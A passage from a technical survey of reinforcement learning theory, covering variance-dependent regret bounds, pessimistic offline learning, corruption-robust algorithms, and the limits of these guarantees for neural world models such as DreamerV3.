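A small variance helps only if d is not too large. Bakhtiari and colleagues note that a first-order bound should be excellent in a logistic model whose best achievable cost is about e^(−S), but the exponential growth of the ordinary eluder dimension can cancel the gain. Their localised dimension avoids this problem. However, their bound for reinforcement learning still has a factor of √H in its leading term and assumes a form of Bellman completeness.

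### Alternatives that estimate or model the variance

Earlier methods obtained similar guarantees through variance-weighted regression, in which the learner estimates the variance of each target and divides the squared error by it, so that noisy observations count for less. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and others used this approach in 2024 to prove horizon-free bounds for classes with small eluder dimension. The variances must be estimated separately, and these estimates need their own confidence bounds.

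Maximum likelihood automatically gives more weight to errors where the variance is low. Overestimating a probability by 0.01 lowers the expected log-likelihood per observation by about 0.0002 when the true probability is 0.5, and by about 0.003 when it is 0.01. This approach requires the stronger realizability assumption of model-based learning.

*More Benefits of Being Distributional* analyzes a third approach, which learns the distribution of the total reward instead of a transition model. Its bounds also depend on the variance of the total reward, but they keep an explicit polynomial factor of H. They also require a distributional version of Bellman completeness. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* suggests this condition may be less restrictive in practice than it looks, because distributional methods often perform much better than ordinary ones. That survey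 also reports Aldo Pacchiano's second-order bound for contextual bandits, which assumes only that the function class contains the true mean reward.

### Sharper bounds and lower bounds since 2025

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues removed the last logarithmic dependence on H from the regret bound for tabular MDPs while keeping the leading term optimal. Their bound is of order √(|S||A|K) + |S|⁸|A|³, up to logarithmic factors in |S|, |A|, K and 1/δ. One of the two best earlier bounds had a factor of √(log H) in its leading term. The other did not depend on H, but its leading term was √(|S|⁹|A|³K).

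The logarithm is hard to remove because each estimated row of the table has to give accurate averages for H different value functions. Treating them as H arbitrary functions adds a log H term to the bound, and covering all possible functions multiplies the bound by |S|. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, with nonnegative rewards and a fixed rule, the optimal value of a state never increases as fewer steps remain. If the values are rounded down to multiples of ε, the list of ten values for a ten-state problem can change at most 10/ε times. With ε = 0.01, there are at most 1,001 different lists, even for an episode of a billion steps. Plain rounding can introduce variance, so the algorithm treats values close to the average separately.

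With ten states and four actions, the second term of the bound is 6.4 billion. The bound is therefore vacuous until K exceeds that number, and the leading term does not dominate until about 10¹⁸ episodes. The second term of the earlier bound is |S|²|A| log H, which in this example is smaller unless log H exceeds 16 million. The new result therefore settles how regret grows in the long run but has little bearing on problems of practical size. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the second term can be reduced or whether it reflects a real difference between reinforcement learning and bandits.

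Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the same version space and optimistic planning for a learner that has no rewards and imitates an expert's recorded demonstrations. The number of episodes it needs has a leading term of order σ² · d · log N/ε², where σ² is the largest variance of the return, plus terms for learning the reward. They also prove a lower bound of order σ² · log²|M| · e^(−n)/ε² for n demonstrations. In their hard examples, the models correspond to sign vectors, so log|M| is proportional to the vectors' length and log²|M| corresponds to d · log|M|. With few demonstrations, the two bounds agree up to logarithms, which is evidence that the variance, the dimension and the class size can all be necessary at once. However, the factor e^(−n) makes the lower bound negligible after a few dozen demonstrations.

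For tabular problems with random losses, *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(|S||A| · V · K), where V is a variance weighted by how often the learner visits each state-action pair, and proves it optimal up to logarithmic factors. For problems without episodes, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives a regret bound that is both minimax-optimal and variance-dependent, though its lower-order terms contain an extra factor.

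A variance-dependent bound cannot be tight for every sequence of variances. For rewards that are linear in d features, *Variance-Dependent Regret Lower Bounds for Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a simple reason. If the first d rounds are free of noise, the learner can determine the reward of every action exactly and has no regret afterwards, however noisy the later rounds are.

Gap-dependent regret bounds can be large even when the variance of the return is small. These bounds grow like log K and depend on how much worse each suboptimal action is than the best one. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) constructs problems, with rewards of up to 1 per step, in which the variance of the whole return is a constant but the regret still carries a factor of order H². The regret in these problems depends on a conditional variance, which is the variance of the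 reward still to come once the agent is in a particular state. A state that the agent rarely reaches adds little to the variance of the whole return, but its conditional variance can be as large as H².

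## Learning from a fixed or corrupted dataset

So far, the learner has chosen its own policies and collected new data after each mistake. In offline reinforcement learning, it receives a fixed set of recorded episodes and must output a policy without collecting more data. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, name health care, digital marketing and robotics as areas where experiments can be costly or dangerous.

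Optimism fails when the learner cannot collect new data. If every recorded episode follows the direct route, the version space still contains the earlier table in which moving up from the starting corner leads straight to the goal. An optimistic learner chooses that move. A single attempt would rule the table out, but an offline learner cannot make it.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by its lowest value under any model in the version space,

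V_min(π) = min_P V_P(π),

and outputs the policy π̂ with the highest score. In the robot's case, the direct route scores close to its true value if there are enough recordings. A policy that starts by moving up scores 0, because some surviving table traps the robot in the top left corner.

Let π_c be a comparator, meaning any policy against which we want to measure π̂. If the true model P* is in the version space, then V(π̂) ≥ V_min(π̂) ≥ V_min(π_c). With P_c as the surviving model that gives π_c its lowest value, the simulation lemma yields

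V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π_c) − V_min(π_c) ≤ Σ_h E_{π_c,P*} [ TV( P_c(· | s_h, a_h), P*(· | s_h, a_h) ) ].

Pessimism removes the model's error on the learner's own policy from the bound, whereas optimism removed its error on the optimal policy. The remaining error is on the states and actions that the comparator policy visits, where the learner cannot collect more data. The proof must therefore assume that the dataset covers these states and actions, and this assumption replaces decoupling.

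### Coverage measured in model error

The traditional measure of coverage is the density ratio, the largest value of d(z)/ρ(z), where d(z) and ρ(z) are the frequencies of the state-action pair z under the comparator and in the data. It is infinite if the comparator ever uses a pair that the data lack. Wang and colleagues compare model errors instead:

C(π_c) = max_{h, P∈M} E_{π_c} [ Hel²(P, P*; s_h, a_h) ] / ( (1/K) Σ_k Hel²(P, P*; s_h^k, a_h^k) ).

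The numerator of C(π_c) is a model's expected squared Hellinger error under the comparator, and the denominator is its average error on the K recorded episodes at the same step. C(π_c) is never larger than the density ratio, because d(z) is at most that ratio times ρ(z). For the table class the two are equal, since a table can be wrong at the worst-covered pair and correct everywhere else. In more structured classes, an error at one pair usually implies errors elsewhere, so C(π_c) can be far smaller than the density ratio.

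| Model class | Recorded data | Comparator | Density ratio | Ratio of model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip class | Robot shuttles between the first two cells | Direct route | infinite | at most 1 |
| Tile and carpet mixtures | Half on pure tile, half on half-carpet cells | Drives only on pure carpet | infinite | 10 |
| Twenty lamps, each depending on itself and one neighbour | All lamp patterns equally often | Keeps every lamp on | about a million | 4 for each lamp |

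The second and third rows use versions of the coefficient from Uehara and Sun. For linear features φ, the coefficient is the largest ratio, over directions x, of the expected value of (x · φ)² under the comparator to its expected value in the data. For factored processes such as the lamps, their algorithm constrains each lamp's model separately, so the data need to cover only the four joint states of a lamp and its neighbour. They also prove a bound for linear structure with unknown features, in which coverage depends only on the true features.

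### The proof of Uehara and Sun

Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization receives n transitions whose state-action pairs are drawn independently from ρ. It fits a model by maximum likelihood, then keeps every model whose squared TV distance from the fit, averaged over the recorded pairs, is at most ξ, a constant times log(|M|/δ)/n.

The true model passes the learner's test because the fitted model's squared TV error, averaged over the data, is of order L/n. The likelihood bound gives this rate for the expected squared error under ρ, and Bernstein's inequality limits the difference between this expectation and the data average to order √(vL/n) + L/n, where v is the variance of the squared error. Since the squared error lies between 0 and 1, v is at most its mean, which is of order L/n, so the difference is also of order L/n. A concentration bound that doesn't use the variance would limit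 the difference only to order √(L/n), and the final guarantee would shrink only like n^(−1/4).

**Every surviving model is accurate.** Both P* and any surviving model P are close to the fitted model, so by the triangle inequality the average squared TV distance between them on the data is at most 4ξ. Applying Bernstein's inequality again bounds the expected squared TV distance under ρ by a quantity of order ξ.

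**Coverage transfers the accuracy.** The expected TV error under the comparator is at most the square root of the expected squared error, which is at most C(π_c) times the error under ρ. With discount factor γ and rewards of up to 1 per step, the result is

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ c · √( C(π_c) · L/n ) / (1 − γ)²

for a numerical constant c. Scaling the total reward to 1 removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

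A variant keeps the models whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, as the online algorithm does. It has the same guarantee and extends to infinite classes through bracketing numbers.

Bernstein's inequality is unnecessary if coverage refers to the recorded pairs themselves, as in the definition of C(π_c) above. With β = 2L, the squared Hellinger errors of any survivor sum to at most 2L over the data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the H steps gives

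V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ 2√( H · C(π_c) · L/K ).

For the slip class with C(π_c) = 1, H = 8 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1 after about 29,500 recorded episodes, even if the robot never left the first two cells.

The bound holds for all comparators simultaneously, including policies whose actions depend on the whole history. Earlier guarantees that assumed only a realizable model class required the data to cover every policy. Uehara and Sun also show that converting the model class into value functions and applying a pessimistic value-based method adds the logarithm of the number of policies to log|M| in the bound. For the robot, this would add about 111 to the slip class's 4.6, even counting only policies that ignore the past.

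### A bound that depends on the comparator's variance

Wang and colleagues analyse the likelihood-based variant with β = 4L. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ c · [ √( C(π_c) · Var · L/K ) + C(π_c) · L/K ],

where Var is the variance of the comparator's total reward. The variance of the policies that produced the data does not matter. If the true transitions are deterministic, only the second term remains, so the gap shrinks like 1/K.

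The proof uses the mean-difference lemma, as in the online case, but avoids the online proof's long recursion. Let E = C(π_c) · L/K, which bounds the comparator's expected squared Hellinger errors up to a constant, and let A be the summed variance of the model's next value along the comparator's path. The lemma and Cauchy–Schwarz bound the value gap by order √(A · E) + E. To replace A by Var, the proof must again bound the variance of the difference between the model's value function and the true one. The offline proof takes expectations under the comparator instead of following a sampled path, so it adds no new noise and the value-gap bound controls this variance directly. Hence A is at most of order Var + E, and for a finite class the final value-gap bound does not depend on H, even logarithmically.

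### A table with a minimum visitation probability

Suppose an operator places the robot in a uniformly random cell at the start of each recorded episode, then presses one of the four buttons uniformly at random at each step. Moves between neighbouring cells are equally likely in both directions, so the robot's position stays uniformly distributed and each of the 40 state-action pairs has probability 1/40 at every step.

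The comparator's frequency at any state-action pair is at most 1, so C(π_c) is at most 2/ρ_min, which is 80 here, once every observed frequency is at least ρ_min/2. If every pair has probability at least ρ_min in the data at every step, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 2 log(|S||A|H/δ)/ρ_min² episodes are enough to reach these frequencies, or about 33,000 for δ = 0.01. A Chernoff bound, which is tighter for rare events, reduces this to about 3,300.

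The direct route has variance 0.025, and log N for the table class is about 400. With constants and logarithms set to 1, these are the numbers of episodes that different bounds require for a gap of 0.1:

| Bound | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Total variation, √(H · C · log N/K) | 26 million |
| Variance-dependent, for general classes | 530,000 |
| Specialised to tables, √(1/(K·ρ_min)) + \|S\|/(K·ρ_min) | 10,000 |

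The last bound, which Wang and colleagues quote from Ren and others (2021), does not improve when the environment is deterministic. Wang and colleagues' own bound does, but on a floor without slips it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 25 million episodes, when both are near 0.001. For tabular problems, Steier reports that Li and others have shown model-based pessimism to be minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors, with the sample size proportional to the coverage coefficient.

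### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

Finding the policy with the best worst-case value is computationally hard for general model classes. Uehara and Sun therefore also propose a Bayesian algorithm, which draws a fresh model from the posterior before each small policy update. The sampled models make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the errors of one particular model. The guarantee holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior.

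Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, optimize return averaged over the posterior, using a policy that can revise its beliefs after deployment. Unlike a pessimistic learner, theirs may choose an untested action if its average return is high enough. They prove that the expected KL divergence between the posterior's models and the true dynamics controls the regret, which falls as 1/√N with N transitions under regularity conditions. In simulated locomotion tasks, their predictions of the deployed policy's return had less than a quarter of the average error of a standard value-based estimator.

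### Partial coverage without a model

Value-based learners need more than coverage of the optimal policy. Researchers already knew that, with only this coverage, a function class containing Q\* is not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that adding Bellman completeness is still not enough.

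In the hard example, the agent first chooses between two actions, each leading to a random state in a different large group. From group B, the agent reaches a state where an action that appears in the data earns a reward of 1. From group A, it reaches a state where earning the same reward requires one of two actions absent from the data. All the states in both groups therefore have the same optimal value, and the class of four value functions cannot distinguish them. The initial action leading to group B also has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ.

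The learner can detect this difference in reward with about 1/Δ² samples, or it can wait about √|S| samples until the same group state appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of a recorded transition. The lower bound for finding an ε-optimal policy is of order min{√|S|, 1/Δ²}/ε. With a trillion states, Δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the bound is of order ten million samples, although the class has only four functions and the data cover the optimal policy to within a factor of 2.

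The result is consistent with the model-based guarantee. Although the family has only four value functions, a realizable model class for it must include every way of dividing the states into the two groups, so log|M| grows in proportion to the number of states.

Liu, Snyder and Wei split the loss into an estimation error and a decision complexity, which measures how hard it is to choose a safe policy given the remaining uncertainty. Their decision complexity resembles the decision-estimation coefficient, except that it tests each candidate model under that model's own optimal policy, because an offline learner cannot gather evidence with its policy. They give three conditions for controlling each part, and seven of the nine combinations are new learnable settings. For soft Q-learning, which adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, they reduce the sample complexity from order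 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε².

### When an adversary alters the transitions

The likelihood bound requires every recorded next state to come from P*. Ye and colleagues study an adversary that sees the current state and action and can replace P* with another distribution P′ for that transition. The size of the change is the largest value of |P′(s′)/P*(s′) − 1| over the possible next states s′. For example, raising the robot's slip probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for one move is a change of size 8. The adversary cannot produce next states that are impossible under P*. For each step of the episode, the corruption level Γ limits the sum of these sizes over all K episodes.

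A corrupted transition does most damage at a pair with little other data. The online algorithm therefore divides each transition's log-likelihood by a weight

σ = max{ 1, I(z)/α },

where I(z) is the TV information ratio, computed with the same weights on past data. In the table class with λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a transition from an unvisited pair counts for a tenth of its normal weight. Transitions count fully once the weighted number of visits to the pair reaches about 100.

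Let b² be the threshold of the version space. Corruption of size c can distort the weighted log-likelihood by order c · b · I(z)/σ, which is at most c · b · α. The total distortion at each step is at most of order α · b · Γ. Choosing α = √(log|M|) · log B/Γ makes the total distortion comparable to ordinary sampling error, so a threshold of order log²B · log|M| still keeps P* in the version space. The proof needs B, the limit on density ratios introduced earlier, because otherwise the adversary could make a rare next state common and change some models' likelihoods by an arbitrarily large factor.

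Transitions with full weight contribute the usual term to the regret. For the others, σ = I/α, so the squared weighted ratio I²/σ equals α · I. The squared weighted ratios sum to about d, the eluder dimension, so the values of I sum to at most d/α and the corresponding model errors to about b · d/α, which is d · Γ. Over H steps, the regret is at most of order

H · log B · √(K · d · log|M|) + H · d · Γ,

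up to logarithms. For a fixed problem this is √K + Γ. Without weights, the same analysis would multiply Γ by √K.

Ye and colleagues also prove that the additive term is unavoidable in linear Markov decision processes. With d features and enough episodes, every algorithm has expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)Γ/64 on some problem, even if it knows Γ.

If Γ is unknown, the learner must set α from a guess Γ̄. If the guess is high enough, the guarantee holds with Γ̄ in place of Γ. Otherwise, the regret can grow in proportion to K. Setting Γ̄ = √(K · log|M|/d) keeps the bound at the same order as without corruption. For the slip class and a million episodes, this choice allows a corruption level of about 2,100, which corresponds to raising the slip probability to 0.9 on about 270 moves at each step.

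The offline version combines the weights with pessimism. Since all the data arrive together, the algorithm recomputes the weights repeatedly until none of them more than doubles. Its bound for a single comparator, the optimal policy, uses a coverage coefficient that still contains the weights. To remove them, Ye and colleagues assume uniform coverage. For any two models, the average squared TV distance on the data must be at least κ times the largest squared distance at any pair. The gap to the optimal policy is then at most of order

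H · log B · √( log|M|/(K · κ) ) + H · Γ/(K · κ).

For the operator's random data and the table class, κ is about 1/40, so corruption adds about 320 · Γ/K. The lower bound is of order Γ/(K · κ), which lacks the factor H. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to κ, which is of order 1/H in their hard examples.

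## What the assumptions mean for neural network models

The model classes in the examples so far have at most a few thousand parameters, but in practice the model is usually a neural network with millions. Researchers call such a network a world model when it learns an environment's dynamics and is then used for planning or for training a policy. The regret theorem covers a world model only if the model class is small enough, the decoupling constant is moderate, the true dynamics lie in the class, the learner can carry out the optimistic search, and every episode starts afresh.

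### Counting ten million parameters

Suppose a network has ten million weights, each between −1 and 1, and shifting all of them by at most r changes the next-state probabilities by at most 1,000·r in total. For n transitions, the likelihood proof needs brackets about 1/n² wide. A grid of about 2,000·n² values per weight is fine enough, so

log N ≈ 10⁷ · log(2,000 · n²).

For episodes of 20 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and the most favourable decoupling constant, d = 1, the typical theorem with its constant set to 1 gives log N ≈ 760 million and requires about 30 trillion episodes, which would take a million years at one per second. A network with a thousand weights would still need about two billion episodes. If the environment is deterministic, the variance-dependent bound still requires about six billion episodes for the large network, even with its extra logarithms set to 1.

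The same obstacle remains when an algorithm fits predicted values instead of next-state distributions. *Model Selection for Generic Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Ramachandran, 2021) builds on a value-regression algorithm that keeps a model while its total squared value error stays below roughly 8H²·log N. Each transition adds at most H² to that total, so the algorithm could not rule out any model of this size before about 2.3 billion transitions.

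In practice, world models learn from far less data than the guarantees require. On the Atari 100K benchmark, an agent gets 400,000 frames of each of 26 video games, about two hours of play per game. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world-model agent DreamerV3 reaches a mean score of 97% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. For a ten-million-weight network and this amount of data, the likelihood theorem bounds the root-mean-square TV error by 58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

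**Norm-based bounds.** The other standard approach measures the size of the weights instead of their number. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, use the sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random signs when each input may depend on the earlier signs. For two-layer networks with bounded weight norms, their regret bound (of a weaker kind, described below) depends only logarithmically on the input dimension and does not depend on the width, the number of hidden units.

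Norm-based bounds typically limit the total squared prediction error over n transitions to order R√n, where R depends on the norms. Parameter counting gives a total of order log N, which hardly grows with n but starts in the hundreds of millions. The norm-based bound is much better at realistic sample sizes if R is small. For deep networks, though, R usually contains the product of the layers' norms. Ten layers of norm 2 give an R of about 1,000, and the bound is then vacuous until n exceeds about a million. With ten layers of norm 5, it is vacuous until n exceeds about 10¹⁴.

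Neither kind of bound explains why world models work. Both hold for every function the network could represent, without accounting for which of them gradient descent tends to find or how regular real environments are. Parameter counting also predicts that a larger network needs more data, while in practice larger networks often generalise better. The most promising formal remedy is probably the prior in optimistic posterior sampling, because the negative log of the prior probability near the truth replaces log N in the bound. If random weights landed near the truth with probability e^(−1000), the 760 million would fall to 1,000. But proving that the probability is that large requires knowing a good deal about the true dynamics.

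### A single neuron can hide a prize

The decoupling constant is a worse problem, because it can be exponential in the number of inputs even for one neuron. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, consider the neurons

f_u(x) = max( 0, ⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − ε) ),

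where u and x are vectors of length 1 with m coordinates. The output of f_u is ε at x = u and drops to zero once x points in a slightly different direction. Now choose many unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1 − ε. Each f_u is then ε at its own vector and zero at all the others. If the true function is zero everywhere, a learner can test every vector but one, observe zero each time, and still not know the value at the last.

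A packing argument gives at least (1/(2ε))^(m/2) such vectors. With ε = 0.1, that is about ten million for m = 20 inputs and about 10³⁵ for m = 100. A single neuron can therefore contain the same hidden-prize problem as the earlier tree.

A large eluder dimension does not always make a problem hard. Foster and Rakhlin, for example, describe a ReLU class with a large eluder dimension that another algorithm learns efficiently. But Dong and colleagues prove that one-layer ReLU networks in general are hard to learn for any algorithm. In their setting, the action a is a point on a sphere in m dimensions, and the reward can be, for example, max(0, ⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9) for an unknown θ. In 20 dimensions, this reward is zero except on about one 70-millionth of the sphere. For the general class, every algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(m−2)) samples to come within ε of the best action. This problem is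 a bandit, which is a special case of reinforcement learning, so full reinforcement learning with such networks is at least as hard.

Optimism can fail even when the true reward function is simple. In a second example, the true reward is linear in the action, and m well-chosen actions would determine it exactly. The model class, however, contains all two-layer networks of width m. For almost any untested direction, some network in the class fits all the data and predicts a bump of extra reward there. The optimistic learner tries that direction, finds no extra reward, and eliminates only an exponentially small part of the class. Its sample complexity is therefore exponential, even though it uses the tightest upper bound consistent with the data.

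The exponential lower bound on the eluder dimension of ReLU neurons comes from the ReLU's flat side, not from nonlinearity itself. Li and colleagues show that a highly nonlinear class can have a small eluder dimension, using parities as an example. On a panel of m lamps, each function in this class reports whether the number of lit lamps in some fixed subset is odd. Representing the class by a monotone function of linear features takes at least 2^(m/2) − 1 features, yet its eluder dimension is at most m, because parities are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2. For monotone functions of m linear features, the known upper bound on the eluder dimension grows like m·(L/μ)², where L and μ are the largest and smallest slopes. The ReLU has μ = 0, so this bound is infinite. A "leaky" ReLU has a small positive slope on its flat side, which makes the bound finite for a single neuron. But two leaky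 neurons can combine into an exact ReLU, so the exponential lower bound applies again once the network has a second layer.

### Ways around the exponential bound

**Local guarantees.** Dong and colleagues aim for a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves, rather than the best policy. In the bandit version of their algorithm, ViOlin, an online learner proposes a distribution over models in each round, and the algorithm plays the action with the highest average predicted reward. The training loss penalises errors in the predicted reward and in the reward's slope and curvature, which the algorithm estimates from the real rewards of nearby actions. If the last action was not near a local maximum, a model with an accurate slope or curvature predicts a higher reward for another action, and playing that action raises the real reward too.

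For reinforcement learning, the loss is the squared error of the predicted next states along the paths of the current and previous policies. The regret is typically of order T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. The policies must be random and vary smoothly with their parameters, and the transitions and rewards must be deterministic. With noisy rewards, finding even a local maximum can provably take a number of samples proportional to the action dimension.

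The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since it compares the learner with the worst approximate local maximum. In the hidden-cap example, every action in the flat region is a local maximum with reward 0, so a learner that always gets reward 0 satisfies the theorem. The result is valuable when all local maxima are good. For instance, if the reward is concave in the action, ViOlin's regret against the best action is of order T^(7/8).

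Coverability C depends on the environment, not the network, so a larger network does not raise it. But C can be infinite, as in the hidden-cap example, where each policy plays one point on a continuous sphere. C also replaces only d, so the bound still contains the factor log N.

**The localised eluder dimension.** Bakhtiari and colleagues bound their localised dimension, which ignores scales above σ, only for link functions whose slope stays above 1/κ, which excludes the ReLU. Even for logistic models, σ has to be tiny. With scores down to −10, κ is about 66,000 and σ is at most about four in a million. Localising would not help with the ReLU construction anyway, because it removes long sequences at large scales, whereas the number of vectors in the construction, (1/(2ε))^(m/2), grows as the scale shrinks.

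### When the true model is outside the class

No finite network reproduces the dynamics of a real robot exactly. Suppose the best model P̄ in the class is within ζ of the true dynamics in TV at every state-action pair. By the simulation lemma, the value of any policy under P̄ is within Hζ of its true value, so the policy that is optimal under P̄ is at most 2Hζ worse per episode than the true optimal policy. But the learner first has to find P̄, and likelihood measures the error of P̄ in KL divergence rather than TV.

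Let η be the largest KL divergence of the truth relative to P̄ at any pair. After n transitions, the log-likelihood of P̄ can fall about ηn behind that of P*. The threshold β must grow by the same amount, or P̄ leaves the version space and the optimism argument fails. Apart from random fluctuations, repeating the likelihood argument for a surviving model gives

Σ_i Hel²_i ≤ 2 log(|M|/δ) + ηn.

The total now grows with the data. After decoupling, the bound on the loss per episode never falls below order H·√(d·η). By Pinsker's inequality, η is at least 2ζ² if P̄ is actually off by ζ somewhere, so the bound for learning is larger than the bound for planning in the best model by at least a factor of order √d.

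Suppose the robot's moves succeed with probability 0.91 in half the cells and 0.89 in the other half. The best slip model assigns 0.90 to every cell, so ζ = 0.01 and η is about 0.00056. Planning with this model loses at most 0.16 in reward per episode. With constants set to 1, the floor H·√(d·η) is 0.19 for d = 1. For a class with d = 40 and the same η, the floor is 1.2, which is more than the maximum reward in an episode.

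When the data are fixed, poor coverage amplifies the error in the same way. If the misspecification is bounded only on average over the data, a policy that visits the worst-modelled states C times as often as they appear in the data can suffer C times the squared error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this amplification as unavoidable. If the misspecification is bounded at every point, the amplification is sometimes avoidable, and in online learning that depends on how strong a structural condition the environment satisfies. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improves earlier regret bounds for model-based and value-based methods when the error is small only locally. This assumption is more realistic for a network that is accurate on ordinary states but very inaccurate on unusual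 ones.

Misspecification does much less harm in one setting. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies bandits whose objective penalises departures from a reference policy. The best policy then changes smoothly with the estimated rewards, so the loss from a small estimation error grows only with the square of that error. Over T rounds, misspecification adds Tζ² to the regret, which is 0.0001 per round when ζ = 0.01. However, this regret is measured on the penalised objective, and the learner has to know ζ in advance to set its exploration bonus.

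When the model classes are nested, a larger network brings the class closer to the truth but raises log N. Enlarging the class improves the bound above only if it lowers η by more than twice the increase in log N, divided by n. If log N is estimated from the parameter count, an extra million weights would have to lower η by about 0.1 with a billion transitions.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a learner that chooses from nested families of transition models and runs in epochs of doubling length. Before each epoch, it fits every family to all earlier data and picks the smallest one whose average loss is below a threshold. Its regret matches that of a learner given the right family from the start, apart from a term that grows as log T, where T is the number of steps.

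The proof makes the very strong assumption that every model in the next smaller family mispredicts the expected next value by a fixed margin at every state-action pair. For example, on a floor with one oily cell, the slip class is too small, but its best model is still exact in the other nine cells. A neural network that is too small would also typically fail in only some situations. Only the result for linear models avoids this assumption.

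*Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) tests model classes by their rewards instead of their fit. A class stays in use as long as its average reward, plus the regret per step allowed by its theoretical bound, is at least the average reward of a larger class, up to a small correction. A wrong class can pass this test indefinitely only if its average reward is nearly as high as the right one's, and the paper uses this to bound its regret. This criterion is more sensible than fit for a world model, since a small network can mispredict irrelevant details without doing harm.

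### The cost of the optimistic search

The optimistic learner maximises over all models in the version space and all policies at once. Planning can be intractable even when the model is known. Suppose an agent sets n binary digits in turn and receives a reward of 1 if they satisfy a known logical formula. A small network can compute the formula, but finding the best policy means finding a satisfying assignment, which is an NP-complete problem. The optimistic learner must also search over the model's weights while keeping the likelihood within β of its maximum, which the learner also has to find.

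Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, remove the constraint. Their method, MEX, adds the estimation error to the objective with a fixed weight. For likelihood, it chooses the model that maximises

V_P(π_P) + λ · L_n(P),

where π_P is the best policy in P. Since P* is one of the options, the chosen model P_k scores at least as high as P*, and the likelihood inequality for finite classes gives

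V* − V_{P_k}(π_k) ≤ λ[ L_n(P_k) − L_n(P*) ] ≤ 2λ log(|M|/δ) − 2λ Σ_i Hel²_i.

P_k may therefore fall short of optimism, but by at most 2λ log(|M|/δ). The last term lowers the regret bound for every error that P_k makes on past data, and decoupling uses this reduction to offset the model's error on the new policy. Let d be the generalized eluder coefficient. With λ of order √( d / (K·log(|M|/δ)) ), the regret is of order √(d·K·log(|M|/δ)), times a power of H, which is the same rate as the constrained search.

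MEX does not need a version space, posterior sampling or an inner loop to tune λ. It still has to maximise a non-concave objective over networks, so the theorem applies to an ideal optimiser. The MEX paper also describes practical versions built on two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, and reports that they outperform those methods on simulated robots with sparse rewards.

P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed a similar objective, reward-biased maximum likelihood, for adaptive control in 1982. "Optimistic World Models", by Mete and colleagues, turns it into one extra training loss for DreamerV3, which fits its world model to recorded experience and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. The new loss pushes up the probability of a generated transition if the outcome was better than the agent's value network predicted, and pushes it down if the outcome was worse.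 This is the usual policy-gradient update, applied to the model instead of the policy. A small entropy term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain, and the ordinary likelihood loss keeps the model close to the data.

The weight on the optimistic term is only 0.0001. At 0.1, performance was poor on the sparse-reward control task used for the sensitivity test. The extra loss lengthened training on one game from 115 to 138 minutes.

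On Atari 100K, with ten random seeds per game, the mean human-normalised score rose from 97% to 153%. Two games account for about 97% of this gain. In Krull, the mean score doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few unusually high-scoring runs produced the increase. In Up N Down, both the mean and the median rose more than threefold. Over the other 24 games, the average rose from about 70% to 72%. A second world model, STORM, improved from 76% to 81% when trained with the same loss.

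The results on sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most, are modest but mostly positive. When the agent receives joint positions and velocities as input, the mean score on a sparse cart-pole task was 747 with the new loss and 664 without it. On a sparse version of the harder acrobot task, the scores were 35 and 8. In the game Freeway, DreamerV3 scored zero with and without the new loss.

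The theory does not cover this training procedure. Reward-biased likelihood converges only if the weight on the reward shrinks to zero slowly enough that its product with the number of transitions grows without limit. Mete and colleagues keep the weight constant and leave analyzing the gradient version to future work.

### Learning without resets

Every bound so far assumes that each episode ends after H steps and the next one starts from the same initial state. Resetting is easy in a video game, but someone has to carry a warehouse robot back to its starting position.

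Osband and Van Roy's analysis of posterior sampling extends to a single unbroken run. The learner divides time into artificial episodes and starts each one from wherever it happens to be. Rewards are discounted by γ, and the regret is the lost fraction of the largest possible total. As γ approaches 1, the regret, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, is at most of order

τ · D · √( d_K · d_E · (1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)) ).

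Here d_K and d_E are versions of the Kolmogorov and eluder dimensions in their episodic bound, although this bound has d_K + 1. D is the largest number of independent directions in which the candidate next-state distributions can vary at one state-action pair. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the effective horizon halves the average loss.

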